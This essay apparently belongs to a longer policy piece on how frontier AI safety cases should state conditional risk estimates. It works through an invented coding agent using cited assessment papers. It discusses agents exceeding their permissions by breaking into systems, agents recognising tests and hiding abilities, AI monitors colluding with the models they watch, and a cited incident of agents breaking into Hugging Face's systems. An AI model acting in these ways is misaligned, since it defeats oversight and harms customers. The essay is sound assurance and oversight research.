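*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) applies a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. Reviewers look for doubts about each step. Until someone resolves a doubt, that step counts as "unsupported", and so does every claim that depends on it, including the final claim that the system is safe. Decision-makers can accept an unresolved doubt only after someone has assessed how likely and how severe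 the resulting harm would be.

This requirement doesn't work for some of the most important doubts, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can test a model for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so a company might promise to watch for them after release. If reviewers doubt that the company would notice in time, the method requires them to assess the risk from an attack they can't describe.

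Barrett and colleagues also calculated how confident assessors must be in each step. They took a small part of the argument in which seven components all had to be true. For 95% confidence in that whole part, assessors needed about 99.3% confidence in each component, since seven doubts of 0.7% add up to about 5%. The paper treats the doubts as independent, but like EFSA's sum of probabilities, this sum is a valid upper limit on the total doubt however the individual doubts are related.

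A third group of researchers builds numerical models of risk. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) estimate how many people would attempt an attack in the next 12 months, how often they would try, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much damage it would do. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack.

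Murray and colleagues simplify their calculation by assigning zero probability to routes to harm they have not modelled. They also assume that the tests they rely on to assess AI models are accurate. They expect that if they included a probability that these tests underestimate the models, it would matter more than any other number in the calculation. They disclose this in a discussion of limitations near the end of the paper, where an official who wanted only the estimated damage could easily miss it.

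*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed AI risk models. Because the models cover only some of the ways AI could cause harm, many of their results are in effect lower bounds. A lower bound can help a company compare two safeguards, but it cannot show that the total risk is below a limit. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording every assumption with the evidence for it and how confident the assessors are in it.

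Companies do not always name the assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 50% on this point because the framework acknowledged that its safety cases needed many assumptions but did not spell them out.

### A claim about a coding agent

A company following EFSA's rule could publish both a numerical estimate and the assumption it could not quantify. Suppose a company wants to sell an AI agent that writes and runs code for other businesses. The example and the numbers below are invented.

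The assessors first need to define the harm precisely, and they choose an incident that causes at least $100 million of damage. The amount matters because a claim about losses this large is of little use to a customer that a $50 million loss would bankrupt. They also need a rule for attributing incidents to the agent, since Jackson and colleagues note that it is often hard to tell how much AI contributed to an attack. An incident counts if an agreed panel of investigators finds that it would not have happened without the agent.

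The period matters just as much. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the probability of harm can be low for each interaction with an AI system but much higher over a year of interactions. If the agent carries out 30 million tasks a year, a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster in each task becomes a 3% chance over the year. The assessors choose the period from 1 January to 31 December 2027.

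The assessors consider two routes to this harm. In one, criminals use the agent for a cyberattack. The assessors expect at most 400 serious attempts in the year, each with at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of doing $100 million of damage, so the probability of harm by this route is at most 2%.

In the other, nobody intends any harm, but the agent goes beyond its permissions while working for a customer, for instance by breaking into a system to get a file it needs. The assessors combine test results with their own judgement:

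| Step | Rate | Number in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks the agent carries out | | 30 million |
| Attempts to exceed its permissions | 1 in 10,000 tasks, from tests | 3,000 |
| Attempts that the company's monitors miss | 1 in 100 attempts | 30 |
| Missed attempts that do $100 million of damage | At most 1 in 1,000 | At most 0.03 |

An expected 0.03 incidents means that the probability of at least one is no more than 3%. The assessors think they have been slightly cautious about both routes, so they report less than 2% and less than 3%. For the two together,

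P(either route) ≤ P(criminals) + P(agent) < 2% + 3% = 5%

The assessors then allow for weak testing. The testers had only two weeks and used simpler tasks than customers would. The assessors have seen how much more other testers found when they had longer, so they can judge how much the weak testing might matter. After discussing what could justify a bigger change, they raise their upper bound to 8%.

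The assessors cannot judge whether the agent recognises tests and behaves differently in them. Longer testing would not settle this, because an agent that behaved well for two weeks because it recognised the tests might do the same for two months. The assessors therefore find no reason to rule out any probability, from 0% to 100%, that the agent behaves differently when tested.

### The conditional version

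The assessors could then publish this conclusion:

> The probability is less than 8% that version 1 of the agent, running on the company's servers from 1 January to 31 December 2027, will cause an incident with at least $100 million of damage, either because criminals use it for a cyberattack or because it exceeds its permissions. This probability holds only if the agent is no more capable of harmful actions in use than in our tests, and attempts them no more often. We cannot say how probable that is, or how much higher the risk would be otherwise. Without this assumption, the probability could be anywhere up to 100%. The company must keep its monitors running and its limits on the agent's access in force. We have not assessed other ways in which the agent could cause harm.

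The claim covers only two routes and leaves out other possible ones, such as criminals using the agent to design a weapon. The last sentence keeps readers from mistaking 8% for the total risk.

The assumption is only that the agent behaves no worse with customers than it did in tests. If it behaves better, "less than 8%" is still correct.

The details that EFSA requires for each unquantified uncertainty could follow in a table:

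| What assessors must report | What they could write about the agent |
|---|---|
| Where it arises | In both routes, because the estimates of what the agent can do and how often it exceeds its permissions come from tests |
| Its cause | The agent may recognise a test and act differently |
| How it affects the result, but not by how much | If the agent hides abilities or behaves better in tests, the risk is higher than we estimate |
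| Why it is difficult to quantify | Nobody has yet observed the agent at work for customers, and we cannot tell how it would have acted in a test it did not recognise |
| The assumption they have made | The agent is no more capable of harmful actions in use, and attempts them no more often, than in tests |
| What could reduce it or help to quantify it | Tests copied from customers' real tasks, and a month of close monitoring with a tenth of the customers |

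A decision-maker would also want to know how wrong the assumption could be before it mattered. Suppose a regulator tolerates a probability of up to 10%. The assessors estimate 8%, and 3 of those 8 percentage points come from the assumed 3,000 times a year that the agent exceeds its permissions. If it did so 5,000 times, those 3 points would become 5 and the total would reach 10%. This margin covers only the number of attempts, and it would not apply if the agent were also more skilled than it seemed.

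The company can check the number of attempts soon after release. A tenth of the customers would give the agent about 250,000 tasks in a month. In those tasks, the company should expect about 25 attempts if the agent behaves as it did in tests, but about 42 if it attempts this at a rate of 5,000 a year across all customers. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

### Why the regulator needs 98% confidence

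Before release, the regulator has no such count. By the formula for the spinach and the tea, if *q* is the probability that the assumption is true and harm is certain when it is false, the risk stays within 10% only if

0.08 × *q* + 1 × (1 − *q*) ≤ 0.10

which means that *q* must be at least 0.90 / 0.92, or about 98%. If the harm had only an even chance of happening when the assumption was false, *q* would still have to be about 95%.

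As in the spinach example, more work on the part already assessed would help little. If better ordinary testing brought the 8% back down to 5%, in the worst case the regulator would still need to be about 95% sure that the assumption holds. Learning that the assumption was more than 50% probable would not be enough either, because the risk could still be as high as 54%.

A regulator that keeps to the 10% limit therefore cannot approve a full release based on the conditional conclusion, unless it has its own reasons to be 98% sure. But it could approve a one-month release to a tenth of the customers if it accepts the smaller risk from that trial.

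### The inconclusive version

The assessors could instead write:

> We cannot conclude whether the probability of such an incident in 2027 is below 10%. Our estimates of what the agent can do and how often it exceeds its permissions come from tests. We do not know whether its behaviour in tests represents its behaviour in use. If it does not, the probability could be anywhere up to 100%.

As with the tea, the inconclusive version leaves out what the assessors could quantify. The regulator would have less reason to pay for a trial release, because it would not know whether the agent would meet the limit if the trial went well.

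The conditional version is therefore better when the decision-maker can investigate the assumption, and when the result under that assumption would affect the decision.

The inconclusive version is safer if most readers will see only a headline, because "less than 8%" is easy to repeat without its condition. It is also better when the assessors have specific reasons to distrust the tests, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6. If the coding agent's output often mentioned being in a test, the assessors could still publish "less than 8%", but the figure would depend on an assumption they had reason to doubt.

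A third option follows from Barnett and Thiergart's rule against drawing conclusions beyond the tests. The assessors could report only that the agent tried to exceed its permissions in 1 in 10,000 test tasks. That is true however the agent behaves in ordinary use, but readers would probably apply the figure to ordinary use without having seen the assumption this requires.

### Conditions that the company controls

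The company does not know whether the agent will behave in use as it does in tests, but it controls whether the monitors stay on. If assessors put both conditions in one list of assumptions, the company could switch off the monitors and later excuse an accident by pointing out that a condition had failed.

Customers control some conditions too. Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its models were unable to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly working against the people in charge. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) suggested applying the claim only to a particular environment with particular oversight.

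In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) then tried to reuse the case for an imaginary robot maker that wanted a Google model to write its software. They found that the argument relied partly on oversight inside Google, which a customer does not get with the model. They recommend that AI companies follow railway engineers, who supply a component with a list of the conditions for its safe use and what the buyer must do.

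For the coding agent, the conditions could be divided up like this:

| Condition | Who can make it true | How to report it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is no more dangerous in use than in tests | Nobody, once the agent is on sale | As an assumption of unknown probability |
| The monitors check every task | The company | As a commitment, with published records of any failures |
| The agent cannot reach payment systems | The customer | As a term of the contract, with an estimate of how many customers keep to it |
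| The agent is still version 1 | The company | As a limit on the claim, which ends when the version changes |

Assessors can usually put numbers on the middle two rows. For example, a company knows how often its monitors have broken down. Without monitors, nobody would catch any of the agent's attempts, so a task would be 100 times as dangerous. If the monitors were off for 1% of tasks, which is less than four days' work in a year, the risk from the agent exceeding its permissions would rise from 3% to about 6%. Assessors should therefore estimate how often the monitors fail and include the effect in the probability, instead of making "the monitors never fail" a condition.

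A company may also wrongly believe it is keeping a commitment, as Anthropic did before it found the gap in its classifiers. Somebody has to test the monitors regularly, for instance by sending them attempts they should catch.

### When the assumption fails where it matters most

The agent could behave as it did in tests in 99% of its tasks and still be far more dangerous than the assessors estimated. Suppose that in the other 1%, or 300,000 tasks a year, it has access to valuable systems and can tell that they are real. If it exceeds its permissions in 1 in 1,000 of these tasks, it does so 300 times a year, and the monitors miss 3 of those attempts. Because the systems are valuable, each missed attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of doing $100 million of damage.

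That raises the probability of an incident by as much as 30 percentage points. But the year's total number of attempts rises only from 3,000 to about 3,270, far short of the 5,000 at which the company would have become concerned, so it would miss the problem if it monitored only the total.

The company should therefore count attempts separately for the tasks in which the agent could do the most damage, and apply the condition separately to those tasks. Based on the test results, it would expect 30 such attempts in the year, but it would find 300. It could still find this out too late if one of the first attempts succeeded, so the agent should start with access to less valuable systems.

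This problem also affects the regulator's arithmetic. The worst-case figure of 98% already allows for harm being certain if the assumption is false. Someone who guessed that the risk would then be only 20% would need to be 83% sure of the assumption. But 20% could be much too low for an agent that can tell tests from real work and exceeds its permissions only when the stakes are high.

Using several risk models would not solve this. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing models built on different assumptions and being more confident when they agree, which is sensible for assumptions about, for example, how criminals choose their targets. But if all the models use results from the same tests, an agent that hid its abilities would make every estimate too low, so the estimates could agree closely and all be wrong.

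Another response is to build safeguards that would work even if the agent were hostile. The robot maker in the study by Barrett and colleagues did this, so the possibility that the model recognised tests no longer undermined the main part of its safety case. This would be much harder to do for the coding agent. If the agent tried to exceed its permissions in all 30 million tasks, the monitors would miss 300,000 attempts, and at the assumed rate of damage about 300 of those would each cost $100 million or more.

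The company would need far better safeguards, and whether they worked would depend on further assumptions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the example of an AI monitor, which must not collude with the model it is watching. Tests in which people try to get past a monitor are also informative only if those people are skilled enough.

### Moving bad news into the conditions

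A company that wants a lower number can get one by adding a condition. Suppose the assessors think there is a 30% probability that criminals will find a way round the agent's filters. The risk from criminals is 6% if they do and 0.2% if they do not. Overall it is

0.3 × 6% + 0.7 × 0.2% ≈ 1.9%

which is how the assessors could have got their "less than 2%". But the company might prefer to announce "0.2%, if the filters hold". That statement is true, and the number is about a tenth of the real estimate. Nearly all the risk is now in the condition.

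EFSA's rule forbids this, because the assessors could give a probability for the filters. But a company can claim that it has no idea whether the filters will hold, and readers can't tell whether that is true.

Outside assessors could check each condition by asking the company's experts to go through EFSA's probability scale and explain why they could not rule out any part of it. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) calls for independent assessment when the consequences are severe, people dispute the assumptions, or an institution's incentives make its own review hard to trust. All three could apply to a company assessing a product it wants to sell.

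Barrett and colleagues compare the process to a trial in which the company's team, like a defence lawyer, argues that the system is safe, and the reviewers look for flaws in the argument. They cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch, partly because the reviewers were not looking for confirmation that the system was safe. This single success does not show how often outside reviewers find such problems.

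Reviewers also need independence and information. The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that an organisation that has provided services to a company should not later audit it, and the paper suggests studying whether to assign evaluators at random. But even an independent reviewer can do little without the evidence. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case complained that it cited a threat analysis that it did not provide.

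Publishing every detail could help criminals by showing them which safeguards the company was least sure of. Barnett and Thiergart accept this as a reason to withhold some information, and Jackson and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to trusted technical bodies. For the coding agent, the public could read the conditions while only the outside assessors saw how the filters worked. A company should not be able to use this exception to omit the condition from the headline claim.

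Listing conditions could also penalize honesty, because a company that lists ten may look less safe than one that lists two. Barrett and colleagues found a similar problem in their calculations. A more thorough safety case tends to get a lower confidence score because every added step adds some doubt. Outside assessors can reduce this problem by applying the same checklist of possible assumptions to every company.

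### Unknown problems in a new field

Benford and colleagues let food assessors leave general conditionality unstated, including the possibility of unknown factors. That is more reasonable for a pesticide that toxicologists have studied for decades than for an AI agent that is a few months old.

Suppose there is one chance in 100 that the assessors' whole approach is seriously wrong, and that the risk is 50% if it is. Even if the assumption about the tests is true, the risk could then be

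0.99 × 8% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 8.4%

which is hardly different from 8%. With one chance in 5, as might be realistic in a new field, it could be

0.8 × 8% + 0.2 × 50% = 16.4%

Now the possibility that nobody has mentioned adds more than the two routes that the assessors studied.

AI safety arguments can go out of date quickly. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety case depended on its models lacking the stealth and the understanding of their situation that scheming requires. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that such arguments would probably no longer work for the most capable models, citing an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

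AI assessors should therefore state the general conditions that EFSA's assessors can leave out. They could also estimate how much these conditions matter by counting how many earlier safety claims companies had to withdraw or revise within a year. If one in five were withdrawn or revised, a decision-maker should be wary of a new claim meant to last 12 months, even if nobody can find anything wrong with it. The count would miss claims whose errors nobody noticed.

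### Dates and events that end the claim

An expiry date can limit the damage from an outdated claim. In the robot maker's safety case, the claim expires after three months. If the company moves to a new version of the model, the coding agent loses permission to add code to the product until the company has checked the case again.

But stating a risk over a shorter period can make it look smaller. If the 8% is spread evenly over the year, the figure for three months is about 2%, although the agent is no safer. A regulator that tolerates 10% a year should therefore not apply the same limit to a three-month figure.

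A date alone is not enough, because a claim can become false the day after publication. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop generally agreed that new evidence should prompt a review, and the paper gives examples such as a much more capable model, a new kind of attack or the failure of a central assumption. For the coding agent, the assessors could add this to their conclusion:

> This claim ends on 31 December 2027. It ends earlier if the company changes the agent, if the monitors stop checking any group of tasks for more than a day, or if attempts to exceed permissions are on course to pass 5,000 a year. It also ends early if these attempts are clearly more frequent in tasks with access to valuable systems than in tests.

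These events replace a vague worry about the tests with things people can count. They also make it harder for a company to keep quoting "less than 8%" after the basis for that figure is gone.

Ending a claim does not stop the agent, so the company also has to say who will switch it off and how quickly. Barrett and colleagues examined a plan to detect a new kind of cyberattack within a day, revise the safety case within five days and take the model offline within one more. They assigned made-up confidence levels of 60%, 90% and 80% to these steps, allowed for some doubt about the reasoning that connected the steps to the evidence, and got 20% confidence in the whole plan. Their more cautious calculation gave no confidence. A company could improve on such guesses by rehearsing the shutdown and publishing how long it took.
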